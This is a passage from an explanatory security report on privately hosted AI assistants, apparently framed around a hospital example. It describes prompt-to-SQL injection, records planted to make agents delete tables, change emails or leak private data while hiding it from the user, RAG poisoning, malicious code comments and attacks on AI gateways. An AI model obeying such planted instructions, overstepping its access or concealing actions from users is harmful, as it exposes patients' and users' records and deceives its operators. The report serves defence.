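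Ma and colleagues also found that these flaws are harder to repair automatically. Across 20 combinations of AI models and repair programs, the average success rate was 10.8 percentage points lower than for conventional flaws. Many of the failed patches either stopped the attack but broke the feature, or kept the feature working but left it vulnerable. The sample is small, and being harder to repair doesn't by itself make a flaw a new kind.

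MITRE's list is consistent with both views because it includes an entry for failing to check the output of generative AI (CWE-1426) as well as the older entries for each kind of injection.

The disagreement matters most when an application has to run code that the model writes. A chat page has no need to run scripts from an answer, and a parser has no need to execute a tool's inputs, so ordinary fixes work there whatever the model writes. They also work for the hospital's calculation tool if it is limited to arithmetic. But if doctors wanted the assistant to analyse test results by writing and running any Python program, the hospital could not block Python without removing the feature. A malicious program might use the same commands as a legitimate one, so checking the code alone would not always show which one the doctor had asked for.

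## How can text given to the model read or change a database?

An assistant that answers questions from a database usually has the model write the queries. Anyone whose text reaches the model can try to make it write a harmful query, an attack called prompt-to-SQL injection. The attacker may ask for the query directly, or plant instructions in a record that the model reads later. The query can do only what the application's database account is allowed to do.

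### How a question becomes a query

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, explain how LangChain, the framework behind the hospital's assistant, handles such questions. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's latest kidney test result:

1. LangChain fills in a prepared prompt with the doctor's question, the names of the database's tables and columns, and instructions for writing SQL.
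2. The model writes a query for that patient's most recent result. LangChain stops it there, because otherwise it would go on to invent a result.
3. LangChain extracts the query from the model's text and runs it on the database through the application's account.
4. LangChain adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, and the model writes the answer.

LangChain calls this version a SQL chain, and it runs one query per question. A SQL agent can run several, and the model chooses each one after reading the previous result.

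An attacker's text can enter with the question in step 1 or with the result in step 4. In a chain, text in the result can only distort the answer, because the query has already run. In an agent, such text can also lead to further queries.

Parameterised queries, the usual fix for SQL injection, don't help when the model writes the whole query. If staff ask only a few kinds of question, the hospital's developers could write the queries in advance and let the model supply just a patient number or a date. Prewritten queries won't work for the many organisations that want an assistant to answer questions nobody anticipated.

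### The account sets the limit

The database checks whether the account may run a query. It doesn't receive the prompt or the identity of the person who typed the question. The hospital's system prompt might tell the model to fetch only the current patient's records, but if the model writes a broader query, the database will run it.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight vulnerabilities of assistants that analyse databases. One is the use of shared accounts with broad access, like the hospital's. In the paper's example, a user asks for a guide to the database that includes sample rows, and the assistant opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the user's own account could not have opened.

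Now suppose a member of the hospital's staff asks the assistant for the records of a neighbour, who is not their patient, and then asks it to remove the neighbour's penicillin allergy. If the model complies and writes both queries, the outcome depends on the account:

| Account | Request for the neighbour's record | Request to change the allergy field |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The database returns the record | The database changes the field |
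| Read-only | The database returns the record | The database refuses |
| Read-only with per-patient row rules | The database returns nothing | The database refuses |

Row rules, which PostgreSQL calls row-level security, hide any row that the current user may not see, however the query is worded. To apply them, the database has to know which member of staff is asking. The application must take that person's identity from the login, never from the conversation, and the model's queries must not be able to change it.

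A read-only account would also stop the assistant from filing draft notes. The hospital could file them through a second account that can only add rows to a table of drafts and that only the application's own code can use.

Row rules still allow misuse of records the user is entitled to see. If a doctor has 30 patients, planted instructions could make the model fetch all 30 records when the doctor asks about one. The hospital could limit each conversation to the patient whose record is open, but then doctors couldn't ask questions that compare patients.

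### Seven attacks on a job website

In 2023, Pedro and colleagues built a small job-listing website with a LangChain chatbot that used GPT-3.5. The chatbot's account could read and change everything in the database, so any protection had to come from the prompt or the model. The researchers ran each of seven attacks 30 times:

| Attack | Rules in the prompt | Success with a chain | Success with an agent |
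|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | None | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's details | None | 100% | 100% |
| List everyone's details | None | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Read only | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's details | Only the current user's data | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot give a false answer, through a planted record | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
| Change another user's email address, through a planted record | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

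The first three attacks needed no trick because the standard prompt did not forbid anything. A plain English request was enough to change a phone number.

The added rules stopped only the simplest attempts. When told to read and never write, the model refused a direct request to delete a table, but it complied when the attacker's message imitated an earlier exchange in which the deletion had worked. The rule about personal data blocked a direct question about another user's email address, but it failed when the attacker claimed to be that user.

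The 100% figures show that these particular attacks were reliable. They don't measure what share of all possible attacks would work, because the researchers chose seven examples from many attempts and repeated each one with the model's randomness set to the minimum.

Pedro and colleagues also tried six other models from that period. GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna could run both kinds of chatbot reliably, and both direct attacks on a restricted prompt worked on all four. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, that attack changed the address, but then the change either appeared in the model's answer or the model kept repeating the update. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run an agent. The researchers later found prompt-to-SQL flaws in five real applications.

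### Instructions planted in a record

The last two attacks in the table started with a job advertisement. In one, the description contained an instruction to answer that there were no jobs. When another user later asked about the available jobs, the chatbot's query fetched the advertisement along with the others, and the model followed the instruction. In the other attack, the advertisement made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over that user's account. The agent then answered the original question without mentioning the malicious advertisement.

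A patient could do something similar at the hospital through an online form that asks for the reason for a visit, if the answer is stored in the patient database. The patient can't use the assistant, but when a doctor's question brings up that answer, any query the model then writes runs with the doctor's access.

Giving each user separate permissions doesn't stop this attack, as Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) showed in *OMNI-LEAK*. They built an assistant for a staff database with a public table and a private one, which held social security numbers and was open only to privileged users. The attacker, who couldn't access the private table, planted instructions in the public one. When a privileged user asked an innocent question, the instructions could make one agent fetch the numbers and another email them to the attacker.

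Each model was run 3,000 times with different attacks, questions and database sizes. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every four to nine questions, depending on the set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked them once in nine to 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them about once in 500 questions in one set-up and never in the others. Database size made no consistent difference.

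Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the numbers. In a variant without email, the planted instructions were to copy the private data into the public table. Sonnet 4 did this about once in 78 questions with the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned in training to distrust suspicious emails in particular. A read-only account would have prevented the copying, but not the emails.

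A demonstration in 2025 used Supabase, a platform for building applications on PostgreSQL. As Willison (2025) describes it, an attacker submits a support ticket containing instructions, and a developer later asks the coding assistant Cursor to list recent tickets. The assistant then reads private data and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. The database has row-level access rules, but the assistant uses an account exempt from them.

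Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that no customer had suffered a leak of this kind by that September. The company had added warnings to query results, telling models not to follow any instructions the results contained, and had tested models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect AI agents to live data. The hospital can't follow that advice without giving up its assistant, which exists to answer questions about real patients.

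### Results on newer models

Planted queries still work on some newer models, although these models resist many of the old tricks. Wang, Wang and colleagues put malicious SQL in places like table cells and column descriptions, where an assistant might read it and add it to its next query. They tried 25 such attacks on DB-GPT, an open-source assistant, with four different models. Twelve succeeded with GPT-5.2, 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six each with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. In tests of two commercial services, six attacks succeeded against Google's BigQuery agent and none against Databricks.

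These counts include any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single answer, so they don't mean that half the attacks stole data. With only 25 attacks, the differences between models are uncertain.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports much lower success rates from a public competition in which people tried to plant instructions for AI agents in many settings. The rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition had a stricter test of success, which could require the attacker to hide the manipulation from the user as well as cause a harmful action. It was not specific to databases, so its rates can't replace those for DB-GPT.

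Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, gave models ordinary questions together with the permissions of an invented user, such as a sales analyst. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows how often it wrote a forbidden query, as a share of all questions, in three sets of increasing difficulty:

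| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.1% | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.9% | 56.2% | 59.4% |

The last three models have open weights. DeepSeek did about as well as the closed models on the two easier sets, which suggests that open weights are not the problem in themselves. Gemma and Qwen are much smaller, and a hospital with a few graphics processors is more likely to run a model of that size. Violations were more common when a question required data from several tables.

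All the models in these studies now have successors, which may do better. But even a 2% rate would be too high if only the prompt protected patient records. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should still enforce the rules, and that a model's ability to follow them mainly helps it avoid writing queries the database will reject.

### Read-only modes that failed

Some connectors between models and databases are described as read-only but enforce this in their own code, while the database account they use can still write. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined an example connector that Anthropic had published for PostgreSQL. The connector ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of database operations that can't change data. But it accepted several statements in one query, so an attacker could end the transaction and then change or delete anything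 the account could.

Anthropic archived the connector without releasing a fixed package, and version 0.6.2 was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025. The software company Zed Industries fixed the flaw in its own version, 0.1.4.

An account with few permissions would have blocked the unauthorised changes to data, but it would not have stopped an attacker from altering the connection's settings, which the next user's queries could inherit. If the hospital's rules on who can access which rows relied on such a setting to identify the user, a malicious query might be able to impersonate another user. The fixed version accepts only one statement at a time and closes the connection after each query.

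Amazon's PostgreSQL connector checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden SQL, so a crafted query could change data in read-only mode. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) gives 1.1.7 as the fixed version. It describes an account with minimal privileges as the strongest control and warns against connecting as an administrator, because administrator accounts bypass row-level security.

### Four defences and their costs

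Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews, again using GPT-3.5:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission hardening | The chatbot's account can only read | Both deletions and both changes to users' details | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | A program limits each query to rows the user may see | Both attempts to read other users' details | 1.87 milliseconds |
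| A second model as checker | It looks for instructions in query results before the first model reads them | Both attacks through planted records | About 0.4 seconds |
| Preloading | The prompt already contains the user's own data, so the model needn't query for it | Both attempts to read other users' details | 0.7 milliseconds |

No single defence stopped all seven attacks, but together they did. The checker slowed answers the most, adding between 8% and 20% to the time a question took. Preloading makes prompts longer, which costs money and limits how much data it can cover.

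Permission hardening and query rewriting don't depend on a model's judgement. The database itself enforces permissions, but query rewriting relies on a program to find every mention of a protected table, and a mistake there could let an unauthorized query through. The researchers added rewriting because they treated permissions as applying to whole tables. PostgreSQL can also restrict access to individual rows, which does much the same job inside the database, so the hospital could use that feature instead of a separate program.

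The checker is itself a language model, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it too. Pedro and colleagues call it a partial defence, but it was the only defence that stopped the false answer about jobs. Permissions could not block that attack because it needed no forbidden query.

Permissions can also miss leaks that build up over several permitted queries. For example, a hospital manager who may see totals but no individual records could ask how many patients on a ward have HIV, then ask again excluding those aged 84. If only one patient is 84, the difference reveals that patient's status. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this technique on DB-GPT, and between 16% and 44% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Preventing such leaks requires limits on what a user can learn across a whole session, such as refusing totals that cover very few people.

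A read-only query can also overload a database. In one test from the same study, an assistant called LAMBDA tried to combine every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows. LAMBDA stopped responding for 30 minutes because it could not cancel a running query.

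## What have intruders taken and done in real attacks?

An intruder who can run code on one part of the hospital's system can take what that part stores and use whatever it can connect to:

| Where the code runs | What the intruder could take | What else they could do |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Chat histories, uploaded files and login tokens | Act as a member of staff |
| Gateway | Keys to every model, and the prompts and answers that pass through | Use the tools connected to the gateway |
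| Application | The system prompt, retrieved passages and the database login | Read or change patient records |
| Inference engine | The model's weights, and prompts held in memory | Use the graphics processors for their own work |
| Document store | Discharge summaries and letters | Add or alter documents |

Any of these machines may also have a cloud identity, a set of permissions that lets its programs use other cloud services without a password. An intruder who runs code on the machine can use the same permissions.

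The weights are often the least valuable thing to steal. If the hospital uses an open-weight model unchanged, anyone can download the same files for free. Losing a model that the hospital has trained further on its own records would be worse, because the model might reveal some of those records.

### Why a gateway is worth more than a model server

An intruder who breaks into an inference engine usually gets one model and some computing power, but a gateway can hold the keys to many models, including commercial ones that charge for each request. The intruder can keep using these keys from their own computer after the hospital has fixed the original vulnerability, until somebody revokes them.

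The gateway also handles every prompt and answer, as Shriki points out, including any passages from patients' letters.

An attacker can also use a gateway to reach the rest of the cloud account. LiteLLM lets administrators set up routes that forward requests to other addresses without checking them. Shriki found that someone with administrator access could use such a route to steal the machine's cloud credentials. LiteLLM's developers don't consider this a vulnerability and have not changed it, so operators have to protect administrator access and limit what the machine's cloud identity can do.

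### How strong the evidence is

Shriki's finding is a demonstration by researchers, so it shows that the attack is possible, but not that criminals have used it. Honeypots record what real attackers attempt, but they hold no real patients' or customers' data. The strongest evidence would be a named victim organisation, or an official investigator, confirming what an intruder took.

In many of the most detailed accounts, a security company describes a real break-in without naming the victim. These accounts don't fit any of these grades. They are better evidence of harm than reports of attacks on honeypots, but outsiders can't check them against the victim's own account.

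### Inside one compromised gateway

On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) published an account of an attack on a single LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder entered through the gateway's exposed network interface, probably by combining two flaws. The first (CVE-2026-42271) let a logged-in user run commands through LiteLLM's form for testing MCP servers. The second (CVE-2026-48710), in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM relies on, could let an intruder bypass the login.

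Microsoft divides what followed into six stages:

1. The intruder's code searched the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, for model keys, LiteLLM's master key and the database login. It had three ways of sending out what it found, in case the network blocked one.
2. The code downloaded another program and disguised it as an ordinary Linux service.
3. That program checked its privileges, looked for open ports and searched for other criminals' software.
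4. The intruder installed software for mining cryptocurrency, which earns money by using a computer's processing power. They adjusted the processor to mine faster and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks.
5. With the stolen database login, the intruder copied LiteLLM's model settings and the keys it had issued to its users, then sent them out in small pieces.
6. The intruder added their own login key to an account on the machine, along with programs that restarted themselves and files that were hard to delete.

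Updating LiteLLM after such an attack would not stop the intruder from logging in with the added key or using the stolen model keys.

Microsoft investigated two other systems at the same time. One ran RAGFlow, which retrieves passages from documents for a model. The intruder changed the application to send them a copy of any model key an administrator entered. The hidden code suppressed its own errors, so the settings page would have kept working even if the theft failed. Microsoft could not determine which flaw the intruder used. It found no mining on this system, and it doesn't report that the intruder took any documents.

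The other system ran Kestra, a tool for automating workflows. The intruder probably bypassed the login (CVE-2026-49869), then created a workflow that ran commands. Kestra could control the other containers on its machine, so the intruder could also read their settings, which may contain passwords and keys. This intruder also installed a miner.

Some attacks on gateways do not use code injection. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a cryptocurrency miner on a LiteLLM server on 12 June. The server had access to the AI models in Amazon's cloud. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reports that the attacker had guessed the password for SSH, the usual service for logging in to a server remotely. The next day, somebody tried to create a new user in the cloud account. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks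 Moving Into AI Stack* says Darktrace could not confirm that the two events were connected.

### ShadowRay and its return

The largest known campaign targeted Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray accepts jobs over the network and runs the code in them, so anyone can run code on an exposed server that has no login (CVE-2023-48022). Ray's developers dispute that this is a vulnerability because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks. They have issued security guidance but no direct fix, so operators must block outside access.

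Oligo Security reported the first attacks in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), by two of the company's researchers, reports that those attackers compromised thousands of servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords, keys and data. It also describes a new campaign, which may have started in September 2024 and which the researchers discovered in early November 2025. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand. That figure includes honeypots and servers that nobody had attacked, so it is not a count of victims.

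The attackers used Ray's scheduling feature to run their code on every machine in a cluster. They also used hijacked clusters to find and attack others. One cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. To avoid notice, the attackers limited some of their code to about 60% of the available processing power. A cryptocurrency miner's use of the graphics processors also did not appear on Ray's monitoring page.

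Besides taking computing power, the attackers stole a login with full control of a company's production database, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz. On another server, the researchers found 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access. They write that attackers could have stolen material like this, but don't show that anyone did.

Closing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that supplied their code, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub removed their account there a week later, they opened another within two hours. An abstract for a June 2026 talk at an OWASP (2026) conference describes the campaign as still active and growing.

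Lumelsky and Elbaz attributed the second campaign to TeamPCP in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (August 2026). They also hold the group responsible for the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM's packages. Part of their evidence is an internet address that received connections from hijacked Ray servers. According to GitLab's records, someone had used the same address to log in to the accounts holding the attack scripts. The researchers also trace related activity back to 2020, but can't be certain whether the same people or close collaborators carried it out.

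TeamPCP's attacks on software packages have named victims. Headlines from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, report that the EU's security team confirmed a breach of the European Commission's cloud systems and that somebody stole source code from Cisco. These are the nearest cases to confirmed theft from a named victim, but they come from the package campaign, not from attacks on model servers. Microsoft's and Oligo's accounts name no victims.

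### What attackers did to honeypots

Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI software. Its report, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, describes attackers who understood the programs. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not stored in a file. In the same sessions, they tried to find out which models the LiteLLM gateway could reach, which would help them decide whether to steal the keys or use the models through it.

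Some attackers used the same MCP test form as in Microsoft's case. They entered settings for a fake MCP server, which made LiteLLM download and start a miner. The fake server then sent a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. The attackers deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory, which left little evidence on the disk.

Wiz also saw signs of attacks through the model. On honeypots running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED (a tool for connecting programs), commands contacted an internet address that the attackers controlled. This showed the attackers that the target would run their commands, even if they couldn't see its answers. In successful attacks, they then installed a miner. Wiz believes the attackers had sent prompts telling an AI agent to run the commands, but it inferred this from what the honeypots executed and did not capture the prompts.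 If Wiz is right, criminals are already using prompts to run code on a range of products.

The security company Zenity also set up decoys. The Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* reports hundreds of attempted attacks on LiteLLM in six weeks. One coordinated campaign used a flaw in an administrator endpoint (CVE-2026-35029), which LiteLLM has patched.

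Honeypots mostly attract attackers who scan the whole internet for easy targets, so their logs are good evidence of what criminals try on any exposed server. The logs are poor evidence about attackers who choose their victims, because someone who wanted one hospital's records would have little reason to touch a honeypot.

### Flaws that CISA lists as exploited

On 2 September 2026, CISA added CVE-2026-59822, the authentication bypass in LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, and six other flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The notice, as reproduced by viry.cz, cites "evidence of active exploitation" but does not describe the attacks. US federal agencies had until 16 September to fix the LiteLLM flaw, according to CyberExperts. Wiz's honeypots had also recorded attempts to exploit it.

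CISA listed several other flaws in software for running AI models in 2026. The Starlette and Kestra flaws from Microsoft's cases were in the same September notice:

| Added in 2026 | Software | Flaw | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | LiteLLM | SQL injection during key checks (CVE-2026-42208) | See LiteLLM's advisory |
| June | LiteLLM | Command injection in the MCP test form (CVE-2026-42271) | See LiteLLM's advisory |
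| August | Langflow | Code injection without a login (CVE-2026-9198) | Affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 |
| September | LiteLLM | Authentication bypass (CVE-2026-59822) | Fixed in 1.84.0 |
| September | Starlette | Bypass of a check on web addresses (CVE-2026-48710) | See Starlette's advisory |
| September | Kestra | Login bypass leading to commands (CVE-2026-49869) | See Kestra's advisory |

NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* gives the fixed version for that flaw, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) gives the Langflow versions. In November, CISA also listed a flaw in GPUStack, which manages graphics processors for AI models. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026) gives the affected versions and fixes.

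Attackers began using an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM within days of it becoming public in April, according to *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026). The flaw could let them read the LiteLLM gateway's database and possibly change it.

Listing a flaw as exploited confirms that somebody used it, but not how many systems they entered or what they took. A flaw missing from one list may still have been exploited. In late November, VulnCheck added three more LiteLLM flaws to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities. Torres notes that CISA had listed none of them by early December. Fixed releases are available for all three.

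### Selling access to other people's models

Thieves can use stolen model access themselves or sell it. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, describe a criminal marketplace for such access, which they named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine reports that three linked groups, between them, found exposed AI servers, checked that the access worked and made money from it.

Pillar Security's honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. The count shows heavy interest in exposed AI servers, but it doesn't measure the marketplace's sales. The sessions came from several groups, including one that looked only for MCP servers.

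A seller may not need to steal a key. If the hospital's inference engine answered anyone who connected, the seller could pass customers' prompts straight to it. The hospital would lose computing time, and its doctors might get slower answers. If the seller instead used a key stolen from the hospital to access a commercial model, the hospital would be billed for that use.

The buyers' activity can itself be a problem. *Inside Microsoft's Battle Against Cloud-Enabled Deepfake Threats* (Brucato and Chierici, 2025) traces how people used stolen cloud credentials to generate deepfakes with a commercial image model. Microsoft sued the people behind the tools they used in December 2024. The case concerned accounts for cloud-hosted models, but a gateway that holds a key to a commercial model exposes its owner to the same misuse.

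### What the intruders wanted

Most of the intruders in these accounts seem to have wanted to make money from computing power or model keys. Cryptocurrency mining is an easy way to do that because it works on almost any machine, and the attacker doesn't need to understand the victim's data or find a buyer for it.

The group TeamPCP makes money through extortion and partnerships with ransomware gangs, according to its entry in MITRE's catalogue of attackers (MITRE ATT&CK, *TeamPCP*, 2026). Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks combining the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws. Groups like these often threaten to publish stolen files, so they have a reason to look for patient or customer records.

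None of these accounts shows an intruder taking identifiable patient or customer records from a privately hosted model system. The closest is the first ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers took data from working AI systems, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't specify whose data it was. In the second campaign, the stolen database login could have given access to customer records. These accounts are too few to rule out such theft, especially since several come from companies that were watching decoys.

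Victims may not know that data was stolen. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to notice than most theft because it slows a machine down or raises the cloud bill, so it is probably overrepresented among known cases. Copying a few thousand records takes little time or processing power, and if an intruder uses the application's own database login, the queries look like the application's. All staff at the hospital share that login, so investigators might be unable to tell an intruder's queries from a doctor's unless the application separately recorded who made each request.

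Victims who know they were attacked may not say so publicly. Breach notification laws generally cover personal data, so an organisation that lost only model keys or computing time may have no duty to announce the loss. An organisation that reports stolen records may not name the software the intruder came through, so a theft that began in a gateway could already be public as an ordinary data breach.

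## How can an intruder change what the model tells its users?

An intruder can change what a doctor reads by altering the model's weights, any of the text in its prompt, or the software that handles its answer before the doctor sees it. The assistant keeps working, so staff have no obvious reason to stop trusting it.

| What the intruder changes | Access needed | How long it lasts | Trace it leaves |
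|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Write access to wherever the application or inference engine keeps it | Until someone restores the text | A changed setting or database entry |
| Retrieved documents | A way to add one document | Until someone removes it | The document, and perhaps a record of who added it |
| Stored conversations and memory | Write access to the chat database, or text that the model saves as a memory | Until someone deletes or corrects the entry | An altered record |
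| Gateway code | Administrator access, or code execution on the gateway | Until someone removes the code | Changed code or settings |
| Weights | Write access to the model files, or control of their source | Until someone replaces the files | Files that no longer match the originals |

These changes are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Planting a document can require even less access than changing the system prompt, since an outside clinic can do it by sending a letter, but it gives the intruder less control over the result.

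### The system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an intruder who can edit it needs no special skill to change the assistant's behaviour. The change affects every conversation that uses the prompt.

The security company CodeWall found this weakness in Lilli, an internal AI assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey. Lilli's system prompts were in a database that CodeWall could write to through an SQL injection flaw. DHInsights reports that the database held 95 prompts and a single update could have changed Lilli's behaviour for every employee without a new software release or a conventional log entry. CodeWall did not rewrite any prompts. McKinsey patched the flaw within hours of learning of it, and its forensic review found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, notes that CodeWall never published its exact requests,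 so outsiders can't retrace each step.

### Replacing a model under its own name

An inference engine may hold a system prompt too. Ollama can store one with each model, and Liu and colleagues used this feature to design an attack for their LENS framework. The attacker copies a model on the server, deletes the original, and creates a new model with the original's name and a hidden system prompt. Applications request a model by name, so they would use the replacement without any change on their side.

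In August 2025, LENS found 430 public Ollama servers with at least one reachable endpoint. On 417 of them (97%), a stranger appeared to be able to carry out every step of this attack.

On public servers, the researchers sent only the requests they needed to judge how each endpoint responded. They reserved detailed penetration testing for machines that volunteers had set up for the study. They don't say whether they completed a replacement on any public server, so the 97% is best read as the share of reachable servers where the attack looked feasible, not as evidence that they altered 417 models.

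In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked a Llama 3 model how to secure a home Wi-Fi network. With the hidden prompt in place, the model recommended WEP, an obsolete form of encryption that is easy to break, and advised turning off the router's firewall. It also gave sensible advice, such as setting up a separate network for guests. The paper doesn't identify the machine that produced this answer.

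An application that sends its own system prompt, as the hospital's does, may override the one stored in Ollama, but the intruder could put the instructions in the chat template instead. The attack uses Ollama's normal functions for managing models, so the remedy is to restrict who can use them. An administrator might also notice the leftover copy in the server's list of models.

### Documents that the model retrieves

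In document-store poisoning, an attacker adds a document containing a false statement, and the model repeats it. The document doesn't need any instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection may let it through.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions for a planted passage to succeed. The document store must rank it among the closest matches to the user's question, and it must then lead the model to the false answer. An attacker can write one part of the passage to resemble the question and another to make the false claim. The attacker must anticipate the question but doesn't need access to the model. Zou and colleagues note that an insider could plant such text in a company's private document store.

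One attack planted five false passages for each target question in a store of about 2.7 million passages, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions on one dataset. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks of this kind work only when the system retrieves more planted passages than correct ones.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, set a harder test, with one planted passage per question in a store of about the same size. The 921 questions were ones for which the system normally retrieved correct evidence, so the false passage had to compete with it. In one version the passage simply stated the false answer. In the other it also repeated the question, to make retrieval more likely, and claimed that sources giving the correct answer were out of date. Korn tried both on four systems that used the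 same model, GPT-5 mini:

| System | False answers from the plain passage | False answers from the passage that discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval of ten passages | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| An agent that can search repeatedly | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| A debate in which each copy of the model reads one passage | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| A model that writes code to search about 2,600 passages | 18.7% | 27.0% |

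The plain passage resembles an honest mistake or an outdated policy, but it misled the standard system on about a third of the questions. The system retrieved the passage only about 62% of the time. When it retrieved the passage and could otherwise have answered correctly, it gave the false answer in about half the cases.

The last system did best, but it was also given far more correct text, so Korn can't tell whether its way of reading helped or the planted passage was just outnumbered. The debate system is hard to judge because it didn't answer 41.4% of the questions even without an attack.

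Open-weight models are vulnerable too. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models with between 4 and 8 billion weights, small enough for many organisations to host. Each planted document acknowledged the accepted answer, described invented events that had supposedly overturned it, and attributed the new answer to several authorities. Planting one such document per question succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and the dataset.

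The attack may succeed less often in a real deployment, because the document stores in these tests were small. The dataset with the highest success rates had at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones. The dataset with the lowest rates, 61% to 63%, had 9,139 genuine passages. The questions also differed between datasets, so size may not explain the whole difference.

An attacker may not need a separate document for every question. *UniC-RAG* (2025) describes an attack in which 100 texts, planted in a store of millions, steered the answers to about 2,000 questions with a success rate above 90%.

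*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted material can persist across questions and sessions. At the hospital, a false letter about one patient would mostly affect questions about that patient. A false treatment guideline could affect many patients, so the hospital should be stricter about who can add guidelines.

### Comments planted in code

Outside text can also affect the code a model writes. A hospital's developers might use a privately hosted coding model on files that include examples from the internet, and a comment in one of those files could contain an instruction to write insecure code. Deleting the comment later would not fix code the model had already written.

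In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested ten open-weight coding models at the University of Oxford. They gave each model 700 unfinished Python web programs, each with a comment describing an insecure way to finish it. On average, about 85% of the completed programs had a weakness of at least medium severity, ranging from 77.4% to 92.3% across the models. When the same models completed 700 ordinary Python tasks without malicious comments as a control, the average rate was about 4%, ranging from 1.7% to 5.1%.

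The comments may not have caused the whole difference of about 81 percentage points, because the two sets contained different tasks. Every program in the attack set passed a user's input to a sensitive operation, while most of the control tasks offered little opportunity for such a weakness. Giving the models the same programs with and without the comments would have isolated the comments' effect, but the researchers had no matching set.

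The prompt also told the models to complete the parts marked by comments. The experiment therefore shows that models readily follow an insecure request in a comment when the user has asked them to act on comments. It is weaker evidence that they would follow such a request while doing a different task.

The result also depends on the automatic tools that judged the code. Without the tool that searched for known insecure patterns, the rate fell to between about 46% and 79%, still far above the control rate. The comments probably explain much of the difference, but their exact share is unclear from the study.

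### Stored conversations and memory

A language model doesn't remember earlier messages, so the application stores the conversation and resends the relevant parts with each new question. If an intruder edits the stored copy, the model treats the edited version as the real conversation. When Pedro and colleagues tested a job website, a made-up earlier exchange was enough to make the model delete a table it had been told not to touch.

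To edit real conversations, an intruder needs access to the database that holds them. Liu and colleagues note that on the Dify servers whose databases still accepted the default login, anyone who got in could alter the stored chats and documents. An edited chat usually affects only that conversation. Its user might notice the change by scrolling back, unless the intruder edited only messages that the page no longer displays.

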